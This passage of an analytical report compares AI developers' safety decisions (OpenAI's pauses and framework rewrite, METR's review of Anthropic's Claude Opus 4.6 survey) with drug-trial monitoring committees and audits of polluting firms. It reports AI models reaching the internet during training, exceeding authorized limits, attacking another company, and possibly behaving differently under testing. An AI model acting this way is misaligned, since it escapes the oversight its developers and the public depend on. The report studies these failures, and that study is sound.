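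The change did not affect the formal decision process, because the advisory group makes the recommendations. But the group depends on specialists for its evidence, and it matters whom they work for. The Next Web presents a good argument for the new arrangement: specialists who sit with the engineers learn more about the models and can get problems fixed. Boeing's certifiers had the same advantage, but their doubts about the MCAS software never reached the regulator. If OpenAI's specialists do report to the head of safety, they have some protection against this. But the head of safety is still an employee, and the previous one, Johannes Heidecke, left in July as OpenAI moved safety work back into its research division.

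The timing is some evidence that the reorganization did not disable the process. About a week after the reported closure, OpenAI ruled against Astra.

On 18 August, between its first warning about Astra and the final ruling, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because it needed an approach that went beyond the existing document. It had a legitimate reason, since the framework barely covered models that might escape during training. But the company was then judging Astra under a framework it had already called inadequate, while the executives who would approve the new one were deciding what to do with the model. Even with good intentions, they would find it hard to write a rule that prohibited a release they were about to make.

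### What the pauses cost

OpenAI's pauses are the best evidence that it does not always rule in its own favour. The company wrote in August that its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. The pauses also hurt its reputation somewhat. Anthropic said that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

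A more extensive pause followed in September, after a model in training had used a faulty network setting to reach the internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), relaying TechCrunch's reporting, links a suspension of training and tests on OpenAI's most capable models to a series of such incidents. OpenAI said the suspension had put it at a competitive disadvantage.

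OpenAI then held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to the model it had released in September. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had dropped a planned October release because the new model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests. In November, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. This is stronger evidence of restraint than the August pauses, since no known accident involving GPT-6.1 Astra forced the delay. OpenAI could keep selling the earlier Astra, so the delay probably cost it less than it would have cost a company with nothing comparable to sell.

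OpenAI has not published what any of these decisions cost in dollars. The August and September pauses also came when its interests had shifted towards caution. Its models had just attacked another company, House Democrats were demanding answers, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Another accident would have been far more damaging to the company than a year earlier. Pausing under those conditions is to OpenAI's credit, but it is weaker evidence of how the company would judge a dangerous model without outside scrutiny.

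Even an expensive pause can fall short of what the public would want. In the invented example from the first section, a full halt costs the developer $1 billion, and a disaster would cost the developer $10 billion and society as a whole $100 billion. Suppose the chance of disaster is 5 percent and a partial pause would halve it for $100 million. The partial pause saves the developer an expected $250 million, so it pauses. Removing the remaining 2.5 percent risk with a full halt would save society an expected $2.5 billion, more than the $1 billion cost, but would save the developer only $250 million. A selfish developer would therefore choose the partial pause and then carry on. OpenAI's conduct in August is consistent with this, but also with a careful company having solved the problem, and its announcements don't give outsiders enough information to tell which.

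### The framework in December 2026

In early December 2026, more than three months after OpenAI announced the rewrite, the latest known version of its Preparedness Framework was still the one from April 2025. OpenAI had already changed some of its practices. It wrote in November that it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and that a model must pass one safety review before staff can use it outside research and another before public release. It has also begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. These changes are probably improvements, but a company can drop a practice described in a blog post more easily than a commitment in its framework.

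On 1 December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed safety triggers that all developers would share. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time their models were about to pass an agreed level of ability. According to InfoCom, the proposal leaves open who would enforce this and what part governments would play. With shared triggers, a developer that halted would lose less ground to competitors, and the prospect of losing ground is one of the main reasons for a developer to rule in its own favour.

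OpenAI suggested basing the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next words in a text. A number leaves less room for interpretation than a phrase such as "many hardened real-world critical systems". But Pachocki acknowledged that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own models' scores to help establish a common measure, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

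## The independent committee that stopped the torcetrapib trial

OpenAI calculates its own models' scores and decides what they mean. In many large drug trials, the company paying for the research can't calculate or interpret the results while the trial is running. A group of outside experts, called a data monitoring committee, sees the results and advises the company to continue, change or stop the trial. In December 2006, one of these committees advised Pfizer, then the world's largest drug maker, to stop testing a heart drug called torcetrapib. Pfizer abandoned the drug the next day, after spending nearly $1 billion on it.

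### Who sees the results

In 1967, a group advising the US National Institutes of Health proposed such committees for large trials. Someone had to check during a trial whether patients were being harmed, but the group did not expect the people running it to judge this objectively. Drug companies took up the practice more widely in the 1990s. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs in the United States, requires a committee only for certain emergency research on patients who cannot give consent. But in a draft guide for companies, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), it strongly recommends one whenever patients are at risk of death or serious illness.

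Researchers usually assign patients at random to the new drug or to a comparison treatment, and neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking which. An independent statistician breaks the results down by group and presents them to the committee in a closed session. The company sees only combined figures for all patients, such as how many have enrolled or dropped out.

This secrecy makes it harder for the company to bias the trial. A company that knew halfway through that its drug was preventing strokes but not heart attacks could make strokes the main outcome. Secrecy also lets the company change the trial in response to outside news without anyone suspecting its motives.

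### A stopping limit in simple numbers

A committee that reviews the deaths every month should agree with the company, before its first look at the results, on how large a difference in deaths between the groups would justify stopping the trial.

Suppose two equally large groups have had 20 deaths between them. If the drug has no effect on survival, each death is as likely to occur in one group as in the other. Chance alone then produces a split of 16 to 4 or wider, in either direction, about 1.2 percent of the time, and a split of 17 to 3 or wider about 0.3 percent of the time. If the limit is 1 percent, the drug crosses it at 17 to 3 but not at 16 to 4.

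The limit has to be strict because the committee checks the data many times. If it examined 24 unrelated sets of data, a harmless drug would cross a 1 percent limit at least once about 21 percent of the time. The real figure is lower, because each monthly review includes all the earlier deaths, but still well above 1 percent. Committees tolerate more false alarms about harm than about benefit. According to the FDA, it is usually right to require less proof to stop a trial because a drug seems dangerous than because it seems to work.

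The committee still has to use judgment. It can advise stopping before the drug crosses the limit, for example if several kinds of harm appear together. Waiting for a formal limit can delay the discovery of a danger that nobody expected. The committee can also let a trial continue if the drug seems to prevent more harm than it causes.

### Pfizer's trial of torcetrapib

Torcetrapib raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol, and cardiologists hoped it would prevent heart attacks. Pfizer tested it in ILLUMINATE, a trial of 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease. Half took torcetrapib with Lipitor, Pfizer's best-selling cholesterol drug, and the other half took Lipitor alone. Lipitor earned about $13 billion a year and would lose patent protection around 2010, so Pfizer badly needed a successor.

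Pink Sheet's *Pfizer Terminates Torcetrapib Program* (2006) reports that the threshold for action was a difference in deaths with a p-value of 0.01, the same 1 percent as in the example above. After a detailed review in late October, the committee said the trial could continue. On 1 December, it counted 82 deaths among patients taking torcetrapib and 51 among those not taking it.

The coin-toss method suggests how close this was to the limit. With 133 deaths, chance alone would produce a split of 82 to 51 or wider slightly less than 1 percent of the time, but a split of 81 to 52 or wider slightly more than 1 percent of the time. The committee may have used a more elaborate test, and it had other evidence too. Berenson (2006), in *End of Drug Trial Is a Big Loss for Pfizer*, reports that heart failure was also more common with torcetrapib, and that the committee saw no possibility of the results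 turning in the drug's favor. He describes what happened next:

- On the evening of Friday 1 December, the committee called Pfizer to recommend stopping the trial.
- At 7 a.m. on Saturday, Pfizer's chief scientist heard the news. An hour later, the company's leaders were discussing it on a conference call.
- Before 11 a.m., they decided to stop the trial. Pfizer then began telling the roughly 100 hospitals and clinics involved.
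- Shortly after 9 p.m., Pfizer announced that it had given up the drug.

Two days before the announcement, Pfizer's chief executive, Jeffrey Kindler, had said publicly that torcetrapib could be among the most important new developments for heart disease in decades. Nobody at Pfizer had access to the data before 2 December, according to Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007), so Kindler was not hiding the deaths.

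The final figures supported the committee's advice. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* (Armitage, Holmes and Preiss, 2019) reports 93 deaths with torcetrapib and 59 without it. The trial's main outcome, which combined deaths from heart disease with heart attacks, strokes and hospital stays for angina, occurred in 6.2 percent of patients on torcetrapib and 5.0 percent of those not taking it. Half of the patients had been in the trial for less than about a year and a half. Pfizer had planned to run the trial until 2009, and if the extra deaths had continued at the same rate, more than 20 additional patients would have died in each further year.

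Pfizer did interpret one warning sign itself. In October 2006, it released early results showing that torcetrapib raised blood pressure slightly. It called them a "very early snapshot" and said they would not affect the drug's value for the heart. The rise in ILLUMINATE was more than twice as large. Pfizer may still have been right that blood pressure was not the problem. The American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) notes that patients whose blood pressure rose more were less likely to die than those whose pressure rose less. But the reassuring conclusion the company drew about the whole drug from an ambiguous result was wrong.

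### Why Pfizer could hardly refuse

The committee could only recommend stopping the trial, and Pfizer made the final decision. But the drug had crossed a limit set in advance, and Pfizer had no analysis of its own to dispute the result. The committee members had not chosen to develop torcetrapib, so they had little reason to fall into escalation of commitment.

Pfizer could not easily have kept the committee's advice secret either. Under current American rules, a company must investigate a committee's warning about serious harm and report it to the FDA if the drug may be the cause. Ethics boards must also be told about important new risks to patients in the trial. After a trial, the FDA can ask for the committee's records.

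Once Pfizer knew about the deaths, stopping was also in its financial interest. It needed FDA approval to sell torcetrapib and had little hope of getting it for a heart drug that killed more patients than it saved, so continuing would have meant spending more on a product it would probably never sell. ILLUMINATE is therefore weak evidence that a company will follow advice to give up a profitable product, though it is better evidence that an independent committee can find a danger early and make it hard for the company to explain away.

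### The chair of the Vioxx committee

Merck's VIGOR trial also had a monitoring committee, but critics questioned its independence. According to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, the trial compared Merck's painkiller Vioxx with an older one, naproxen, in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Vioxx roughly halved the number of serious stomach problems, as Merck had hoped. But about 0.5 percent of patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 percent of those on naproxen, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*.

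The researchers suggested that naproxen protected the heart. If Vioxx was harmless, naproxen would have had to prevent about four in five heart attacks, a very large effect for a painkiller. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether naproxen was protective or Vioxx was harmful.

The blog Health Care Renewal (2006) quotes a news report that the committee's chair signed a consulting contract with Merck while some patients were still taking the trial drugs. Merck agreed to pay him $60,000 for 12 days' work over two years. As the trial was ending, he also disclosed that his family owned Merck shares worth $70,000. He denied any conflict of interest and said the committee had already completed its task. Its formal meetings were over, so the contract could have influenced its advice only if he had expected it before they ended. There is no proof that he did, but readers of the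 trial's results could not consider the possibility because Merck had not made his financial ties public.

The committee's handling of the heart attacks is also in dispute. The published article on VIGOR left out three of them. Schnitzer, a researcher who had run trials of similar drugs, says in Pharm Exec's *Thought Leader Scientific Expression* that the committee itself decided to examine heart problems and set a date after which it would not count them. The report quoted by Health Care Renewal says instead that the chair agreed to a plan of Merck's, and that this made Vioxx look safer than it was.

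Apart from the financial tie, the committee may have lacked expertise on the heart, where the unexpected danger arose. A reply to the critical article *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* defends the members as highly qualified specialists in arthritis and the digestive system, together with a statistician. They were well suited to a trial about stomach problems, but the reply lists no heart specialist.

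Merck kept selling Vioxx for more than four years after VIGOR ended. It withdrew the drug in September 2004, after the committee for another trial recommended stopping that trial (Nissen 2006, *ADAPT*). The trial compared Vioxx with a placebo, so nobody could attribute the difference to a protective effect of naproxen.

Merck ran at least one other Vioxx trial without a monitoring committee. Psaty and Kronmal (2008) found that Merck did not promptly give the FDA an analysis in which patients on Vioxx died at about three times the rate of those on a placebo. The figures it submitted in July 2001 covered only the time patients were on treatment, and showed 29 deaths with Vioxx and 17 with the placebo. Both ways of counting have legitimate uses, but Merck could choose the more favorable one because no outside group was watching the same data.

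### What regulators ask of committee members

The FDA now recommends that members have no ongoing financial relationship with the company or its direct competitors, apart from their pay for serving on the committee. A consulting contract like the one in the VIGOR case would not meet that standard. Hogan Lovells' *How to use a data monitoring committee in clinical trials* notes that this wording is stronger than in the FDA's 2006 guide, which said only that members should "generally" have no such ties. Neither version is binding.

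Financial rules cannot make a committee fully independent, because the company usually helps choose the members and pays them. A member who hopes for further appointments has some reason to please the company. The FDA also warns that very strict rules may exclude the people who know the subject best, since many of them have worked with a drug company. It advises against appointing people with strong views on the treatment. An AI developer would have difficulty on both counts, because many experts on dangerous AI abilities have worked for a developer or taken a public position on the risks.

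### What an AI developer would need

To use a committee like this, an AI developer would need a measurable outcome, a limit set in advance and data that it has not interpreted first. The limit would be the easiest to supply. xAI's limit on lying is already a number, and other developers could turn their triggers into numbers without anyone's permission. They would also have to stop changing the triggers while testing a model that might meet them. Drug companies can change a trial's design too, but the FDA discourages unplanned changes by anyone who may have seen the results.

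A good outcome to measure is harder to find. The torcetrapib committee counted deaths, the harm it wanted to prevent. Most safety triggers concern disasters that have not happened, so a committee would have to measure a substitute. For the biological weapons trigger, researchers could randomly give some novices access to the model and others only to the internet, then count how many in each group complete a harmless laboratory task. If 20 people in two large groups succeeded and 17 of them had used the model, the result would cross the limit in the coin-toss example. That would be good evidence that the model helps, but someone would still have to decide how much help is too much.

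Substitute measures can also mislead. Torcetrapib raised good cholesterol by 72 percent and lowered bad cholesterol by 25 percent, so a committee that measured only cholesterol would have called it a success. A model's test scores may be just as poor a guide to the harm it could do. Anthropic's trigger on automated research also lacks a comparison group.

Developers fall furthest short in how they handle data, because their own staff see the test results first, as at OpenAI. Pfizer could run its trial without knowing who was dying, but keeping results from a developer's staff would be difficult, because the developer needs test scores to guide training and its engineers use the model every day. The developer could still let an outside team design and run the final tests and send the results to the committee first. The engineers would have a good idea of what the model could do, but they could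 not choose which results the committee saw.

Even then, a developer could reject the committee's advice more easily than Pfizer could, because AI developers generally don't need a regulator's approval to release a model. If the committee published its recommendation at the same time as sending it to the developer, the developer would at least have to reject it publicly.

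## The staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 and METR's review of it

Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet the trigger for automated research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. When the non-profit METR reviewed this determination in the spring of 2026, Anthropic had already gathered and interpreted the evidence and released the model. By contrast, the committee that monitored Pfizer's torcetrapib trial saw the results before Pfizer did and gave its advice while the company could still stop the trial.

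### Why Anthropic asked its staff

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026, the trigger was the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level ...". Anthropic feared that models with this ability might speed up AI progress so much that its methods for assessing and reducing risk would stop working. The company also saw this ability as an early warning that AI could take over research in other fields.

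Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document it published with the model, describes two sets of automated tests for this trigger. The tests could rule the trigger out, since a model that failed most of them clearly could not do a junior researcher's job. But passing did not show that a model had met the trigger, because the model might still be unable to manage a vague project for a week.

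Claude Opus 4.6 passed most of Anthropic's automated tests. One task was to make a piece of machine-learning code run faster. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster, and the model made it 427 times faster. On the second set of tests, a score below 0.6 would have let Anthropic confidently rule out the trigger. The model scored 0.612, and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, had already scored 0.604. The new model still failed some tasks. For example, when it had to write a program that translates an unfamiliar programming language, it passed 66 percent of the complex checks, short of the required 90 percent. But Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests no longer gave useful evidence for ruling out the trigger.

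The 427-fold result also showed how much a model's ability depends on its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and organizes its work. Anthropic got that result with an experimental scaffold, and its best result with the standard one was 190-fold. A model that could not replace a researcher in February might therefore be able to do so a few months later with a better scaffold and no further training.

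Anthropic also disclosed that its staff, under time pressure, had used Claude Opus 4.6 itself to fix the testing software and analyze the results. The company did not think this had distorted the results, because it had found no sign that the model had dangerous goals. But it acknowledged that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

Anthropic argued that measuring how a model affects the company's own research could be more accurate than building another fixed set of tasks. This is reasonable, because researchers know which parts of their job a test leaves out. But they work for the company that wants to release the model, so motivated reasoning could affect their answers.

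### The survey and the follow-up

The survey asked whether better scaffolding and tools could enable Claude Opus 4.6 to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one. For instance, some doubted that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. According to Anthropic, each of the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic reported the final result as none out of 16.

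Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published later in February, stated that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined". The system card had also given the original answers, but the Risk Report's summary of the survey left them out.

One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be true, but it would mean that the person's answer to the survey question is unknown. A single answer hardly changes the result, but it is more worrying that Anthropic treated missing evidence as support for the conclusion that let it continue.

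Anthropic had not decided in advance how many yes answers would count against the model. It wrote only that it would expect "many affirmative responses" if a model had met the trigger. Without a set number, nobody can say whether five of 16, nearly a third, would have been "many."

Anthropic also changed whom it surveyed. Earlier surveys focused on the heaviest users of its models, while this one deliberately included people from general research and infrastructure. Anthropic explained that heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate, but acknowledged that people with less experience of a model know less about what it can do. The new sample probably represents the company's research better, but the change makes comparisons with earlier models unreliable, including Anthropic's observation that staff reported smaller productivity gains than before.

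Staff explained their doubts about the model by reporting that it missed simple solutions, lost track of large bodies of code and struggled to change a plan when it received new information. Some thought it had enough "raw power" for the job, and said that with some human guidance it had occasionally finished a week's work in less than a day. Half of the 16 estimated that the model at least doubled their productivity. Anthropic's records of staff AI use also contained many real tasks that the model had failed but a junior researcher would have found straightforward. These failures are probably better evidence than the count of yes and no answers, because staff actually observed them.

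Anthropic acknowledged that its case for ruling out the trigger was "more tenuous than for any previous model" and said that models in the near future could well meet it. The responsible scaling officer and the chief executive nevertheless decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not met the trigger.

The decision mattered less than it might have because Anthropic met both requirements that the trigger would have imposed. It already had ASL-3 security, and on 10 February it published the Sabotage Risk Report, which argued that the company had controlled the risk from a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic had done much the same with Claude Opus 4, applying the extra safeguards without conceding that they were required.

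Two weeks later, Anthropic's rewritten framework replaced this trigger with a more demanding one: AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic had predicted shortly before the change that its models might soon meet the old trigger. Meeting it would have been a small burden on the company, so the timing is only weak evidence that Anthropic was avoiding the consequences. But the change did mean that Anthropic no longer had to make a close decision about its next model.

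### METR's objections

Anthropic asked METR to review the part of the Risk Report about automated research. GovAI points out that a Risk Report, unlike a system card, also explains why the company decided to continue. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) rates each objection by how much it matters. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion, while a significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but does not overturn the main conclusion. METR found no critical issues, meaning issues that would have made it reject that conclusion.

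| Objection | METR's rating |
|---|---|
| The lowest possible answer covered any chance below 50 percent | Significant |
| Staff may misjudge how AI affects their work | Significant |
| AI could dangerously accelerate research without fully automating it | Significant |
| Anthropic gave no argument that AI research is an early warning for other fields | Significant |
| The summary counted a missing answer as a "no" | Significant |
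| Anthropic followed up only with staff whose answers implied more risk | Minor |
| The survey's title and wording may have encouraged low answers | Minor |
| Only 16 people answered | Minor |
| The Risk Report did not mention that the survey assumed only "modest" improvements to scaffolding | Minor |

The lowest answer option on the survey's main question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The result would have looked the same whether all 16 people had put the chance at 40 percent or at 1 percent. Anthropic's policy at the time required the company to show that a model was far enough from the trigger, and an answer of "under 50 percent" cannot show that. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1 percent, or letting people write in their own figure.

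METR worried that people might feel more pressure to play down the risk in a follow-up conversation than in a survey. Anthropic gave METR summaries of the conversations, and METR saw no reason to think that the pressure had been strong, but it did not see the conversations themselves.

Even without any pressure, following up with only one side can bias the result. Suppose that four of 16 people think a replacement is likely and twelve do not, and that a quarter of each group misread the question and give the opposite answer. Six people then say yes, three of them by mistake, and ten say no, one of them by mistake. If the company questions only the six, it corrects three of the four mistakes and reports three people instead of four. That is closer to the truth than the original six, so following up was sensible. But any remaining mistakes make the model look less capable, which Anthropic could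 have avoided by also contacting the other eleven people in its survey.

The survey's title referred to ASL-4, the next level of safeguards, and its opening described staff's answers as one of the "main inputs on ruling out or in ASL-4". The most important question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this framing might lead staff to understate what the model could do, though it did not object to telling them what the survey was for. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues observed that people look for reasons to satisfy an audience when they know what it wants to hear, and staff could see from the survey what the company expected.

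Even if all 16 people surveyed had said no from the start, the survey could not have ruled out that about one in six of Anthropic's technical staff thought a replacement likely. If 17 percent had held that view, a random sample of 16 would have missed all of them about 5 percent of the time. METR considered this a minor problem, probably because a larger sample would not have helped much while the lowest answer option covered everything below 50 percent.

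METR had run randomized trials on how AI affects software developers' productivity, and these made it doubt that people can accurately judge the effect on their own work. It especially doubted that they could predict how much better tools would improve a model they had not used for long. The jump from 190-fold to 427-fold with a new scaffold shows how large such an improvement can be. According to Anthropic, some of the staff's experience was also with versions of the model that were still in training. Staff could overestimate a model as easily as underestimate it, so this objection weakens the survey but doesn't show that the risk was higher than Anthropic thought.

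Anthropic argued that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate research. METR replied that AI progress could still speed up enormously without full automation, if AI wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analyzed the results while people chose what to study. This is probably METR's most important objection, because a better survey would not have answered it.

For example, suppose researchers spend 80 percent of their time carrying out projects and 20 percent deciding which ones to do. If AI reduced the time spent carrying out projects to almost nothing, the company would still need every researcher, but they could complete about five times as many projects. The real gain would be smaller, because experiments also need computing power, but it could still be large.

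Anthropic's new trigger already included dramatic acceleration, so METR was asking the company to address its own standard. The Risk Report tracked how quickly Anthropic's models were improving and estimated, with "low confidence", that progress had been fairly steady over the previous year. The doubled productivity that many staff reported also does not settle whether progress had accelerated dramatically, since twice as much work from each researcher does not necessarily produce twice as much progress.

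Anthropic assumed that AI would automate AI research before it automated dangerous research in other fields, such as weapons. METR thought this was likely, but wanted Anthropic to argue for it explicitly and compare how well AI performs in each field. METR did not investigate this itself because it lacked expertise in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

### Agreement with the conclusion

Despite these objections, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based that view mainly on evidence that was not in the Risk Report. METR had tested the model itself, and customers had used it for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and other data, which METR found helpful but not sufficient. If METR had relied on the Risk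 Report alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It would then have asked for much more information, and might have rated some of the issues critical.

This is a serious criticism of how Anthropic made the determination, even though the result was probably correct. Anthropic could not have used months of public experience with the model when deciding to release it, but an outsider could run tests similar to METR's before a release.

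The lack of public reports is also weaker evidence about AI research than about most other fields, because much AI research takes place inside companies that keep their methods secret. Outsiders might not learn that a model had sped up this research until much later. The lack of reports is better evidence that the model, when given ordinary tools, could not replace researchers, because thousands of customers had a strong reason to try using it that way.

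METR (2026) had relied on evidence from after a model's release once before, in its March review of the Sabotage Risk Report. It agreed that the risk of the model causing a catastrophe by acting against its developer's wishes was very low but not negligible. However, it found several parts of the report's argument weak, and wrote that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Such evidence becomes less useful as models grow more dangerous, because a disaster could be the first sign that a determination was wrong.

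### The terms of the review

METR did its first review of this kind in 2025, when it reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. The report assessed the models Anthropic had in use that summer, as practice for future obligations under its framework. METR (2025) received the complete report, an internal team's draft review and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed important employees.

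For the review of the section on automated research, Anthropic gave a small METR team the survey questions, details of the follow-ups, an internal review of the report and some results from its monitoring of AI progress. Without this access, METR could not have known about the survey's wording, the 50 percent option or the missing answer. But Anthropic chose what to share, and METR did not assess whether the company was right to keep that material out of the public report.

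The review took about two months:

- On 6 March, Anthropic shared the non-public material.
- On 25 March, METR sent Anthropic a list of its disagreements, followed by a draft review on 14 April.
- On 27 April, METR delivered the final review in two versions.
- On 8 May, METR published both.

In the original version of its review, METR assessed the Risk Report as it stood. In the updated version, it assumed that Anthropic would state that one person had not answered directly and would add the word "modest" to its description of the scaffolding improvements. METR therefore dropped those two objections, but its verdict stayed the same. METR (2026) advised readers to use the original, which is the better record of what Anthropic had first claimed. METR (2026) had handled the Sabotage Risk Report the same way, with one review of the 11 February version and another of a revised draft from 3 March.

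Showing a company criticism before publication helps the reviewer avoid factual mistakes and lets the company fix mistakes in its own report. But readers may then see only the corrected report and think the company's original work was better than it was. Publishing both versions of the report largely avoids this problem.

METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, so Anthropic could check the review for sensitive information before publication. Anthropic removed nothing. Because the process was still a pilot, Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication, which it did not use. It let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way. If METR had announced a review and then published nothing, people would have wondered why, which gave Anthropic some reason not to veto it.

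The veto could still have influenced the review without Anthropic using it. A reviewer that knows its client can block publication has a reason to soften its criticism. METR also has a reason to stay on good terms with developers because it needs access to their models and staff. METR called the evidence inadequate, so there is no sign that it held back much. But readers cannot know whether it would have rated an issue critical if it could have published without permission. METR wants future agreements to let developers remove sensitive details but not block a whole review.

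### What a review can do after the decision

METR published its review about three months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. By then, Anthropic also had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. A finding that Claude Opus 4.6 had met the trigger would have come too late to affect its release.

The review could still have affected what Anthropic did next. The company keeps the model on computers it controls or rents, so it could have restricted or withdrawn the model, or added safeguards. But reversing a decision is harder than getting it right the first time, because by then customers depend on the model and the executives who approved it would have to admit a public mistake. Escalation of commitment would also make them less likely to reverse it. A late review also cannot undo harm the model has already caused, including through its use inside the company.

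A review done after a determination can more easily improve the next one. METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and a clearer account of how long each person had used the model. It also recommended that Anthropic track measures that might give earlier warning, such as how efficiently new methods use computing power and how much the company spends on different parts of its research. Anthropic could have adopted most of these suggestions quickly and cheaply.

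Executives who expect outsiders to examine their reasoning may also be more careful from the start, though this probably depends on whether they think the reviewer will see the underlying evidence. METR could correct the sentence about "none of the participants" because Anthropic had shared the details of the follow-ups. Someone who read only the Risk Report could not have known that the sentence needed correcting.

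### The rules for external review

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's framework gives external reviewers better terms than METR had in one important respect. Anthropic can stop reviewers from disclosing confidential information, but they may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how the company treated them. This rule doesn't allow Anthropic a general veto over what they publish.

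The framework also tries to prevent conflicts of interest among reviewers. Reviewers and their supervisors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there. A reviewer's income and reputation should not depend entirely on continued work for Anthropic and similar companies. Reviewers must also understand how tests can mislead, for example when a model behaves differently because it detects that it is being tested.

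The reviewers must judge whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound and whether they disagree with its main claims. They must also recommend ways to reduce the risk. They assess whether the cuts in the public version are justified, which METR had not done. Anthropic may divide a report among several reviewers, as long as at least one of them sees each part. This makes it easier to find suitable experts, but it may mean that nobody outside the company sees the whole argument.

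The rules on when a review is required are weaker. Either executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that a report's public version omits too much for an outsider to assess the risk. But that decision requires a review only if Anthropic has also judged that a model in the report meets the research trigger. Otherwise, a review is required only if the trust requests one.

These rules would therefore not have required a review of the February report. They also apply only to Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. If Anthropic releases a much more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the framework does not require anyone outside the company to review the analysis.

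Outsiders can still have some influence before a decision, because Anthropic says it will usually ask trusted outside experts for comments while it drafts a Risk Report, and the two executives receive any comments available when they decide. These comments come at a more useful time than METR's review did, but the framework does not require the experts to be independent or their comments to be public. Full external reviews might still come after the executives' decision, even if Anthropic gets them finished before the board and the trust consider a report.

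### Later determinations in 2026

Anthropic published another Risk Report in August, covering its models as of 15 July. The trust had been able to request an external review since 29 April, two days after METR delivered its criticism of the February report. The trust did not request one, according to thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He wrote that if he were a trustee, he would at least request one next time. That seems right, because METR had just shown that a careful outsider could find a factual error and several serious weaknesses in the company's argument, and the trust could have had the new report checked without the executives' consent.

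In November, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the research trigger, but again described its assessment as uncertain. The condition it ruled out was more demanding than the one its staff had considered in February, which was much closer to the work of a single junior researcher. Anthropic's framework did not require a review of the conclusion because it was negative. A day later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. An outside reviewer could have examined how the two conclusions fitted together and whether the evidence for the second cast doubt on the first.

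## The Gujarat experiment on auditors paid by the firms they audit

An outside reviewer also has a conflict of interest if the company under review chooses it, pays it or can decline to use it again. Anthropic asked METR to review its February Risk Report and decided which internal material to share. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested how much such arrangements matter. For two years, about half of the polluting factories in the experiment followed new rules on who picked, paid and checked their auditors, while the others kept hiring their own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the new rules made auditors about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met a pollution limit.

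### How plants bought their audits

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit, because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

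The system had safeguards. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, its teams had to renew their certification every two years, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants could still shop around for a favorable report, so a reputation for leniency helped auditors win business. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. The low price suggests that auditors often skipped measurements and made up the results.

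The researchers checked the auditors' reports by sending independent engineers to measure the same pollutants again. For dust from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported that 93 percent of plants were within the limit, including 73 percent just below it, at 75 to 100 percent of the legal maximum. The engineers found only 19 percent of plants in that range and 59 percent over the limit.

The engineers' readings did not bunch below the limit as the auditors' did. They would have if plants had cleaned up just enough to pass, or if the state had set the limit where most plants could meet it. The engineers also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. This fits the idea that auditors made up results, since an auditor can write down a narrow pass without taking a sample but needs a real one to show that a plant is very clean.

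### What the reform changed

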